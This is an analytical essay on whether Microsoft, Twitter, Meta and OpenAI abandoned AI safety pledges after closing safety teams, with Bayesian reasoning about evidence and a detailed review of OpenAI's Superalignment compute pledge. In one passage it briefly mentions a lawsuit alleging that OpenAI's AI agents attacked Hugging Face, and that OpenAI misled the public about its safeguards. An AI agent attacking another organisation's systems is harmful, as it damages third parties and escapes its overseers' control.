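Bing Image Creator still exists, and in 2026 it uses a Microsoft model called MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) includes a case study of the model and its predecessor. The key risks its developers identified were explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children. Copying living artists, the memo's main concern, isn't listed. This doesn't prove that the company dropped the issue, because the list is a short summary and Microsoft's lawyers may well handle copyright separately. But the concern is one of the few parts of the team's agenda that outsiders know in detail, and the case study would have been a natural place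 to mention it.

Other parts of the 2026 report look more like the old team's work. Microsoft has a new policy on emotional interactions with AI, which sets limits meant to stop users becoming too attached to a chatbot and adds protections for young people. It has also run workshops where teenagers help write guidance on AI companions. The team was named for questions like these about people and society, although a central policy is not the same as having a colleague in design meetings.

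Authority over products has probably grown. The ethics and society team seems to have had little, judging by the employees' account of Bing Image Creator. Microsoft now reviews generative AI products centrally before release, and it reviewed nearly 2,500 products and features this way in the year to June 2026. A separate process covers uses that could seriously affect someone's rights, safety or opportunities. It handled more than 450 cases in the same year, out of about 1,900 since 2019. The company also has a team that attacks its AI systems to find faults, which carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft said in 2024 that experts from outside the product team do this testing for applications it considers high-risk.

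These figures measure activity. Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day, so many of them must be fairly quick. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated process then determines which requirements apply. That may be a sensible way to handle so many products, but a critic would learn more from how many times reviewers made a team delay or change a planned release.

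It is easy to find out who answers for the work at Microsoft. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, signed the forewords to all three transparency reports. In the 2025 report, Microsoft described a chain of responsibility beneath the company's leaders. Each part of the business has a corporate vice-president accountable for following the policies and a division lead who puts them into practice. A board committee receives regular reports.

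The vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which resembles the committees that did so well in the diversity study but is weak on independence. Its two leaders are Kevin Scott, whom Montgomery had named as a source of the pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to whom Crampton reported in 2023. Scott's seniority could help the council get things done, and somebody has to balance speed against caution. But this arrangement is much closer to the shuttle managers' position than to the separate authority that the Columbia board wanted.

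When the team closed, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, doubted that the arrangement would last. She said in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the company when she visited some years earlier, but she thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the centre. More than three years later, the system is still running and its central part has taken on more work. Bryson may have underestimated the Office of Responsible AI, or she may have correctly seen that a centre was necessary but misidentified which team provided it.

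Microsoft also made a pledge with a yearly deadline. In July 2023 it promised to publish an annual report on its responsible AI programme, and it did so in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company wrote the reports itself and chose what to count, but they give critics far more to examine than a statement that the work continues.

The charge that Microsoft abandoned its AI principles in 2023 therefore fails. The company has more full-time staff on the subject than it had just after the closure, a review process with wider coverage, and executives who answer for it. There is a better case that it gave up the team's particular service of sitting with designers to work out what the principles meant for an unfinished product. Microsoft says it moved people to other teams to do that work, but it has published nothing that shows how much of it they still do. However, Microsoft never promised the public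 that service, so losing it would be a reason to criticise the company's judgement but would not show that it broke a pledge.

### Twitter and Meta

Twitter's case is simpler because the company doesn't seem to have claimed that anyone else would carry on the research of its machine-learning ethics team. The team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had published research that embarrassed the company, including a finding that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces over black ones. Twitter cut the team in November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, when it laid off about half its staff. In March 2023 it published part of the code that chooses which posts people see. That allowed outsiders to inspect the code, but measuring its effects on users also takes data and researchers like those Twitter had dismissed.

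Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, four months after it signed the White House commitments, but kept the staff. Most went to the group that builds its generative AI products and others to the group that runs its AI infrastructure, according to The Information, a technology news site. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

Meta did better than Twitter and somewhat better than Microsoft on people, but its claim is weaker on agenda and independence. Staff in a generative AI group will naturally spend their time on generative AI, while Meta also uses older kinds of AI to rank posts and choose advertisements for billions of people. A critic testing Meta's claim should start by asking who now checks those older systems for unfair treatment, and whether that person reports to someone paid to make the systems more profitable.

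## Weighing a closure against innocent explanations

Outsiders who trace a closed team's work usually find gaps. They may locate most of the staff and a few research papers but learn nothing about the budget. They still have to judge how likely it is that the company gave up its pledge, which depends on how well innocent explanations fit the same facts.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

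Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles for CIA analysts, includes a method for problems like this. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer writes that most analysts pick the explanation they already suspect, find plenty of evidence that fits it and stop looking, without noticing that the same evidence fits other explanations. His remedy is to list all the reasonable explanations first and ask what each one predicts.

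| Why the team closed | What outsiders should see over the next year or so | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company abandoned the pledge | Projects stop, the money goes elsewhere, and the company rewrites the pledge or stops mentioning it | New projects of the same kind, with funding |
| The team's leader left | The company looks for a new leader, or moves the group intact under another manager | Nobody tries to fill the post |
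| General layoffs | Other teams lose a similar share of their staff, and safety hiring resumes when other hiring does | The cuts fall mainly on safety |
| The project was finished | The company publishes results or hands over a working tool | Nobody can say what the team completed |
| The company found a better structure | Named successors have the money and authority to do at least as much | The successors got nothing extra |

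All five explanations produce the same headline, and the company will probably make much the same reassuring statement in each case. Heuer compares evidence like this to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. In an example with made-up evidence, he considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement doesn't help answer the question, because he might make the same statement whether or not he planned to retaliate. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to act. A company's assurance that the work will continue is about as uninformative as Saddam's statement. A budget for the successor team is more informative, because a company is more likely to fund the team if it intends to continue the work.

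Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during layoffs that affected less than 5% of its workforce. A proportional cut would probably have removed at most one person from the team of seven, so the layoffs can't be the whole explanation.

More than one explanation for a closure can be true. A team's leader may resign because the company has already lost interest in the work, and executives can use layoffs to cut work they no longer want. The company may also still be keeping its pledge, but badly, which would explain an angry resignation about as well as abandonment would.

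### How far a closure should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a closure favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of a closure if the company abandoned its pledge, divided by the probability if it did not. Suppose 60 of every 100 companies that abandon a safety pledge close the team within a year, and 20 of every 100 that keep the pledge also close the team, for one of the innocent reasons. The ratio is then 60 divided by 20, or 3.

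A closure is evidence that a company abandoned its pledge only if closures are more common among companies that abandon their pledges than among those that keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who offers a child's rocking movements as evidence of abuse because only 3% of children who have not been abused rock. If 3% of abused children rock too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is not evidence of abuse. Closures could likewise be rare among companies that keep their pledges and just as rare among those that don't, since a company that has given up might keep its team for appearances.

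The jury's verdict for OpenAI against Elon Musk has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He would have been just as late whether or not OpenAI had abandoned anything.

To use the ratio, a critic needs a starting estimate, expressed as odds:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 have abandoned their pledges and 80 have not. Safety teams close at 12 of the 20 (60%) and at 16 of the 80 (20%), so a closure is three times as likely at a company that has abandoned its pledge. Twelve of the 28 closures are at such companies, so learning of a closure raises the probability that a company has abandoned its pledge from 20% to about 43%.

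The closure has doubled the probability that the company abandoned its pledge, but it is still more likely than not that the company kept it. It would be an example of the prosecutor's fallacy to reason that, because only 20% of faithful companies close their teams, a company that closes one is 80% likely to be unfaithful.

Further evidence changes the odds in the same way:

| What the critic knows | Calculation | Chance of abandonment |
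|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a closure yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| The team closed | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| The team closed, and its leader resigned over resources (independent evidence) | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | 75% |
| The team closed, and its leader resigned over resources (overlapping evidence) | 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 | 53% |
| The team closed, but a funded, visible successor took over | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 16% |

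The resignation has a ratio of 4 if it adds entirely new information. But perhaps the company closed the team because the resignation left nobody to lead it. In that case, the critic already counted part of the resignation when counting the closure, and the ratio for the rest might be only 1.5.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the result is most sensitive to the starting estimate. A starting estimate of 10% would rise to 25% after the closure, and one of 40% would rise to 67%. Changing the closure's ratio to 1.5 or 5 gives a narrower range, from 27% to 56%. The starting estimate would matter less if the evidence were stronger. In a paternity case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a genetic match had a ratio of about 1,100, and almost any reasonable starting estimate led to a probability above 90%. The closure of a safety team is unlikely to be such strong evidence.

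People's starting estimates also differ a great deal. When OpenAI whistleblowers published an open letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that it would be a "Rorschach test" in which readers would see their existing views of the AI safety movement. A critic can reduce this problem a little by writing down an estimate based on how well the company has kept its other promises before looking at the closure.

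In this example, a successor is the most important thing for a critic to look for. Finding one lowers the estimate from 43% to 16%, which is below where it stood before the closure. It would also exactly offset an independent resignation. Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence. A company can announce a successor in an afternoon, so a successor should count only if it is doing funded work that outsiders can see.

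### Common errors

In 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the chances of several features of a couple accused of robbery, including the man's beard and his moustache. The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted them. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because multiplying the chances assumes that the features are independent, and men with beards often have moustaches.

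Critics of OpenAI could easily count the same evidence more than once when judging the events of May 2024. The team closed, its two leaders resigned, one of them complained about compute, and Fortune reported that the promised compute had never arrived. A shortage of compute could have caused most of these events, so they may not be separate signs. The Fortune report does add evidence, because the shortage would have been evidence of an abandoned pledge even if the team had stayed open. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left. If a critic gave each of the ten departures a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and treated them as independent, a 20% estimate that the pledge was abandoned would rise to about 94%. But colleagues often leave together, and a researcher whose manager and closest collaborators have gone has less reason to stay.

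It is just as risky to treat several closures as independent. Stan presented OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research as the latest in "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments". Three closures with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability that the invented company abandoned its pledge from 20% to 87%, but only if the closures were independent. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death to get 1 in 73 million. He had ignored the possibility that something in the family's genes or surroundings made a second death more likely, and an appeal court later overturned her conviction. One company's closures may likewise share a cause, such as an executive who reorganises its teams every year.

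The closures' shared cause could also be a loss of interest in safety, in which case the series as a whole would be evidence that the company abandoned its pledge. A critic can test this by checking whether the company closed other kinds of team at a similar rate. Closures count together only if they concern the same pledge, so the end of Mission Alignment adds very little to a case about the compute pledged to Superalignment.

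Reorganisations are common. McKinsey's *Reorganizing to capture maximum value quickly* cites a 2013 survey in which up to 82% of executives had been through one at their current company. For 70% of them, according to McKinsey's *The secrets of successful organizational redesigns*, the latest had happened within the past two years. The goals most often involved simplification. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising, and many of these changes presumably closed no teams, so the figure of 20 in 100 used above can't be drawn from this survey. But a critic who assumes that companies that keep their pledges hardly ever close teams will overestimate how strongly every closure suggests an abandoned pledge.

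News coverage makes a closure harder to weigh, because reporters write about the team that closed and seldom about the one that is still there. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) tested how well people allow for information they don't see. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They received one number themselves and mostly saw others on the same side of 100, and they knew that any missing number was on the other side. In one round, a participant saw 130, 130, 150 and 110. Allowing for the two hidden low numbers would have given an estimate of about 110, while ignoring them gave 130. The true average was 106. Many participants ignored the hidden numbers completely. Drawing their attention to the players whose numbers were missing helped a lot, but showing them that other people disagreed did not.

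For safety teams, the corresponding remedy is to list every team that AI companies set up to carry out pledges, including those nobody has written about lately. The result won't necessarily favour the companies, because a team that loses its staff one by one may also go unreported.

Silence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Heuer advises analysts to ask why they aren't seeing something. It may not have happened, it may be hidden or normally invisible, or nobody may have looked for it. Companies rarely publish budgets for internal teams, so an unpublished budget is almost no evidence of abandonment. If a company used to publish its safety tests with every new model and stopped after closing the team that ran them, the silence would be much stronger evidence.

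Refusing to answer someone entitled to ask is stronger evidence than silence, because refusing is a decision, whereas a company that never mentions an old team may simply not have been asked about it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. That is one side's account, and a company facing a lawsuit has legal reasons to say little, even if it has nothing to hide about its safety work.

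### The argument that OpenAI stopped taking safety seriously

Days after Superalignment closed, Salib (2024) argued on the website Lawfare that the claim in the article's title, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, was the "best explanation" of what OpenAI had done. Salib, a law professor, considered and rejected several alternatives, so the argument is more careful than most.

Salib begins with OpenAI's own repeated statements that its technology could be catastrophic. In 2023, for example, Sam Altman signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This premise is sound, and even readers who think the danger is imaginary can accept it, because it concerns only what OpenAI said it believed.

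Salib adds that Superalignment was supposed to be evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, and that the company had pledged it 20% of its computing resources. Like CNBC's paraphrase, that description of the pledge is overstated, but the basic point still holds.

Salib says OpenAI dissolved the team "almost instantly" when its leaders left. OpenAI told Axios that it had begun integrating the team's work "weeks ago". If so, the closure started before the resignations and may have been part of a considered plan. But that timing also weakens an innocent explanation, because OpenAI can't blame the closure entirely on losing the team's leaders.

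The best evidence in the article comes from Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But a company can put products ahead of safety and still do safety work, so his complaint is more direct evidence of neglect than of abandonment.

Salib also cites the departures of Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on AI governance, and the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Kokotajlo's departure is relevant because he had publicly lost trust in OpenAI's leaders on AGI, but the article gives no reason for O'Keefe's. The board's dispute with Altman was largely about honesty and oversight. Former director Natasha McCauley testified that the board doubted "that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported in 2026. The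 directors had good reason to worry, but a chief executive could mislead a board about safety without abandoning safety.

The argument depends most on Salib's next premise, that the "only reason" for researchers worried about AI to leave OpenAI would be that it had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. OpenAI had the leading models, talented staff and enormous resources, so these researchers could hardly find a better place to work. Salib is right that they gave up a lot, which makes a resignation more convincing than a complaint from someone who stays. But "only" is much too strong, because people also leave when they are exhausted, have lost an argument or think they can do more elsewhere. Miles Brundage gave other reasons when he left five months later, and Fortune noted that his safety complaints were about AI companies in general.

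Salib responds well to the suggestion that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. Both leaders could have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable, so they had little need to defend a pointless team. And if OpenAI had solved the problem, it would presumably have announced that.

The article is less convincing on the possibility that people inside OpenAI had come to disagree about the risk. Salib replies that closing the team only ten months after launching it would still be "wildly irresponsible". That may be true, but it's a criticism of OpenAI's judgement and doesn't make it more likely that the company abandoned its pledge.

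Salib ends with only two possibilities. Either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously, or the people who left were delusional and the company had never meant what it said about risk. The article doesn't discuss OpenAI's own explanation, that its research teams would continue the work, though Salib may have had good reasons to disbelieve it. It also leaves out the possibility that OpenAI still cared about the risk but gave the team too little support.

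Even the best explanation on a complete list may be improbable. If abandonment had a 40% chance, a move to a better structure 35% and a leader's departure 25%, abandonment would be the best explanation but probably wrong. Salib's evidence supports the conclusion that safety research had lost standing at OpenAI by May 2024, which is considerably narrower than the claim in the title.

### How sure to be before acting

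Contract law requires clear words or conduct to show that a promise was abandoned. An observer who instead estimates a probability can count an ambiguous closure as some evidence of abandonment without treating it as proof, but at some point has to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives rough numbers for the legal standards of proof. An ordinary civil claim needs a probability above 50%, "clear and convincing evidence" might mean 75% to 80%, and a criminal conviction might need 95%. One way to choose a threshold is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. If a false accusation is as bad as missing a true one, the threshold is 50%. If it is three times as bad, the odds must exceed 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

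A journalist who wants to state as fact that a company abandoned its pledge should use something like the 75% to 80% standard, because an unfair accusation is hard to take back. For the invented company, the closure and resignation barely meet that standard even if they are independent evidence, and fall well short if they overlap. The journalist can still report the closure, the resignation and the company's explanation, and only needs to verify each one separately.

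The evidence should also be about the particular company. Legal philosophers imagine a rodeo where 1,000 people are watching but only 499 have paid. A spectator chosen at random probably sneaked in, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against one of them on that basis alone. Even if most companies that closed safety teams had abandoned their pledges, a reporter would need evidence about a specific company before accusing it by name.

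An investor can act on the probability without accusing anyone. If abandoning the pledge would cost the investor $10 million through lawsuits and lost customers, a 16% chance that it was abandoned means an expected loss of $1.6 million. That is easily enough to justify asking the company about its successor team before buying shares. By the time there was clear proof, the share price would probably have fallen already.

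A regulator needs much stronger evidence to penalize a company than to ask for its staffing records. Asking takes little effort and does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 20% chance that it is right may be enough. A penalty also requires that the company broke a law. In the Hugging Face case, the California Attorney General issued subpoenas before suing. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and monitoring, but it makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means that it still has to prove them. A regulator concerned about a closed safety team could similarly ask whether the company kept telling the public that the team's work was continuing after it had stopped.

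## OpenAI's Superalignment pledge judged from start to finish

There is more public evidence about OpenAI's promise of compute for superalignment than about any other pledge tied to a disbanded safety team. Former staff talked to reporters, one of the team's two leaders publicly criticised the company, and five US senators asked about the promise in writing. It is still hard to say whether OpenAI abandoned the pledge, largely because the company worded it in two different ways on the same day.

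### What the 20% was for

At the top of its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Read alone, this reasonably suggests that the compute was for the team. Further down, the company wrote that it was dedicating the same 20%, over four years, "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

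Readers disagreed from the start about whether the compute was for the team or for the problem. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post reported that the compute was for the problem and mentioned the new team as an addition.

The second passage deserves more weight because it is more specific, and summaries usually leave things out. The two passages are also compatible if "this effort" meant the whole attempt to solve the problem. On that reading, OpenAI promised the compute for a kind of research and named the team as its main way of doing that research, but did not promise to keep the team.

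Neither passage covers safety work in general. OpenAI described the team's research as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Testing a chatbot for bias, for example, isn't research on controlling systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI also set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. It said in a footnote that success would mean evidence that convinces "the machine learning and safety community". But it added that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", so missing the goal in 2027 would not break its promise, which was about the compute.

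The people who joined the team seem to have taken that promise seriously. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leike also said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had moved to the new one, so when OpenAI later closed Superalignment, it had no separate alignment team of any size to fall back on.

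### The refused requests

The main evidence from before the closure is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which relies on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the sources said the team's share was far below the promised 20%. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra processors for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

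The sources were anonymous, and some may have been colleagues repeating one another's complaints. But they said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they talked, and their accounts agreed with what Leike had said publicly. For both reasons, it is unlikely that the shortage was invented.

It is less clear that OpenAI had fallen behind on its pledge. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth. If it meant 5% a year, OpenAI would have had to provide only about 4% by May 2024, and a team that had received that much could truthfully say it had never had close to 20%. The article shows that the team was short of processors, but since OpenAI doesn't seem to have set a schedule, it can't show that the company missed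 one.

The missing schedule still counts against OpenAI. A company that meant to hand over a fifth of its compute would need to plan for it, and the team's leaders would be the obvious people to tell. OpenAI either had no plan or didn't share it with them.

The sources also disagreed about the timing of the compute shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. A sixth said the shortage had been there from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI changed course, as it would have if it was abandoning the pledge. But if the shortage was there from the beginning, the company may never have intended to deliver the compute, or may have expected to deliver most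 of it later.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders were sincere in 2023. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that machines smarter than people would arrive in his lifetime. He writes that he and a colleague stayed at the office, "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". Pachocki is now OpenAI's chief scientist and was writing three years later, so his account is only mild support. It also describes what he feared, and he could have had those fears while the company gave its processors to other projects.

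Leike's resignation statement is the best evidence from a named source. In posts quoted by CNN (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "sometimes" struggled for compute. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact as well as alignment.

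Leike's complaint was milder than the headlines it produced. He was describing recent months, and his word "sometimes" suggests that the team had enough compute at other times. He also wanted the company to do more about many kinds of safety, which is a disagreement over priorities. Leike knew better than almost anyone outside OpenAI's senior management what his team had received, so his statement is strong evidence of neglect, though not of abandonment.

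### Where the people went

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. In CNN's paraphrase, OpenAI said that spreading them across its research groups would help it "better achieve its superalignment objectives". So OpenAI still said in May 2024 that it had such objectives.

In a long post replying to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote of "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put far more emphasis on testing the models it was building than on theories about controlling future ones. If Kahn was right, this is the closest the company came to saying that it had changed its mind about the research it had promised. But giving that research less emphasis is not the same as refusing to do it, and Altman and Brockman also promised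 to keep "elevating our safety work".

At the end of May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. The members named in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) were Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They would make recommendations on safety decisions across the company, beginning with a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. The article is therefore wrong to describe the committee as a new team with the same job as the one Altman had dismantled.

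A committee like this could have helped by asking what had happened to the compute. But four directors couldn't do the work of 25 researchers, and OpenAI didn't announce that the committee had any processors to allocate. It also included Altman, whose management Leike had just criticised. The committee was at most a new source of oversight, so it shouldn't count as the team's successor.

The only public estimate of how many researchers stayed comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left by August 2024. That group wasn't the same as the Superalignment team, so the figures don't show what share of the team had gone. Kokotajlo himself had left in April and was presumably relying on friends who were still there.

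Still, losing nearly half the specialists in a few months is serious for research that depends on a few experts. Kokotajlo didn't think those who left had acted together. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company moved towards products, though he could not speak for all of them.

Kokotajlo also gave the best evidence for OpenAI's side. He told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Because he was a harsh critic of the company, his account is more convincing than a spokesperson's assurance. At least part of the research therefore continued for a few months after the closure.

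### Five senators ask, and OpenAI answers

On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the copy published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), the list of questions begins with the compute pledge and cites the Fortune article. The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge. If so, they wanted to know what steps it had taken, and if not, what share of its compute was going to safety research. They asked for answers by 13 August.

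The senators' letter is much like a demand for adequate assurance in contract law. They had reasonable grounds for doubt, put the question in writing and allowed 22 days for a reply, but they couldn't treat a poor answer as a breach.

They also misdescribed the promise when they asked about a commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Like CNBC's paraphrase, this wording omits that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. It also broadens the goal from aligning superintelligence to AI safety as a whole, which makes the promise easier to keep.

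OpenAI answered before the deadline. It said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it "had secured" to "AI safety over a multi-year period", and was still upholding that commitment. It added that it had "always intended" the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Altman posted a similar statement.

OpenAI had corrected the senators' first mistake but repeated the second. It had also replaced "the next four years" with "a multi-year period". If that were the real wording, the pledge would have no deadline, and nobody could call it overdue in July 2027 or later. In its three sentences about the pledge, OpenAI gave no figure for compute spent and named no project that had received any, although the senators had asked what steps it was taking.

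One persistent critic of the company responded by accusing it of trying to make people doubt their own memories. As far as he knew, everyone had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. After rereading the second passage of the announcement, he later corrected himself and accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, whichever team did the work. But he still thought the company had violated the spirit of its promise by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come. He also pointed out that OpenAI's reason for denying the team compute was not that other safety work needed it.

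His corrected view is about right, and OpenAI's words "always intended" are half true. OpenAI fairly described its 2023 wording when it denied that the compute was for one team alone. But it was wrong to extend the promise to safety work throughout the company, because it had promised the compute for one research problem and had described its other safety work separately.

OpenAI's answer offers only weak assurance. The company replied promptly and said yes, but the senators had asked a reasonable and fairly specific question, and OpenAI could have supported its answer with a single number. Its general reply is some evidence that it had no good number to give, though it may also have wanted to keep its compute budget from competitors.

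### How much compute OpenAI owed

OpenAI didn't say in 2023 how much compute it had secured. Its chief financial officer has since given totals for each year, measured by the electricity its data centres can use, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026): 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. The research group Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A fifth of the 2023 total is 0.04 GW.

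Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while its electrical capacity roughly tripled each year. The table shows how quickly a fifth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 shrank as a share of its total.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | 20% of the 2023 fleet, as a share of electricity | The same, as a share of computing power |
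|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 1.25% |

If OpenAI promised alignment researchers continuous use of a fifth of its 2023 fleet for four years, it owed them 0.8 of a year's work by that whole fleet. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 16 times as much computing power, so its whole fleet could have done the same work in 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If the promise was only 5% a year, the total is a quarter as large and the work would take less than five days.

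OpenAI could therefore still keep the literal promise even if it had used none of the pledged compute by early December 2026, with seven months left. Over those months, it would need about 9% of its end-2025 fleet under the larger interpretation, or about 2% under the smaller one. The fleet has presumably grown since, so the true shares are probably lower.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI made its promise in July 2023, when it probably had fewer chips running than at the end of the year. But it may also have "secured" chips by signing contracts for later delivery. If it had already contracted for everything it was using at the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be 5% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. That is four times the figure in the table, but OpenAI could still spare it.

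In 2023 the same amount of compute was expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2024. Dividing by four suggests about 96,000 a year earlier, and a fifth of that is roughly 19,000. At about $3 an hour, the going rate for an H100 in 2023, renting 19,000 of them would cost around $500 million a year. The team had 25 or so people, so each would have had more than 700 chips. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI", and executives who were short of chips for products had an obvious reason to put off that expense.

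They also had a financial reason to delay, because computing gets cheaper over time. Contract law would generally allow the delay if OpenAI had simply promised a quantity by a date. But OpenAI promised the compute so that researchers could solve a problem within four years, and research takes time because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. Nobody could do four years of that work in 18 days in June 2027, however many chips they had. If OpenAI met its total that way, it would satisfy the wording of the promise but lose most of the benefit.

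The growth of OpenAI's computing fleet creates another difficulty, because the company could devote the promised amount of compute to alignment without anyone there remembering the promise. The public would still have received roughly what OpenAI offered, so a critic would have little reason to say that the company abandoned the pledge.

### Alignment work in 2026

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any account of the compute it has spent under the pledge. The 20% figure it published in August 2026 is the extra compute that safety monitoring adds to the work it covers, and is separate from the pledge. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it won't pass the cost of that compute on to customers.

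Monitoring today's models is safety work, but it is mostly not research on aligning superintelligence. It would still count under the description OpenAI gave the senators. If the monitoring covered work that used only a tenth of the end-2025 fleet, the extra 20% would come to 2% of the fleet, more than the 1.25% that represents a fifth of the 2023 stock. OpenAI could therefore meet that version of its pledge by monitoring its own models, without any alignment researchers.

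The company's largest research project has a similar problem. In 2023 the Superalignment team set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the pledge's four years run out.

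The two projects are clearly related. OpenAI says the automated researcher will work on both deep learning and alignment, and that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". One reason it gives for the work is that it could "help us solve alignment", which implies that OpenAI thinks alignment is still unsolved. But the 2023 version was meant to be an alignment researcher from the start, while the new one will also make AI more capable, and much of its compute is presumably for that. If OpenAI counted the whole project towards the pledge, it could claim to have met the pledge many times over, but it would be fair to count only the experiments about alignment.

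Other evidence suggests that alignment still matters inside OpenAI. When the company explained its training pause in August 2026, it gave alignment research a separate section, alongside security and monitoring. Pachocki discusses how difficult it is to keep increasingly capable AI aligned and calls for stronger safeguards. One of his sections is about "monitoring generalization", and how models generalise from human supervision was among the first topics on the Superalignment team's list. None of this shows how much compute the research gets, but a company that had dropped alignment would be unlikely to write about it so often.

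Staffing is harder to judge because nobody seems to have published a count since Kokotajlo's, more than two years ago. OpenAI has hired many people since then, but Axios has also reported a new run of departures from its safety and alignment teams. The number of alignment researchers could now be well above 16 or about the same.

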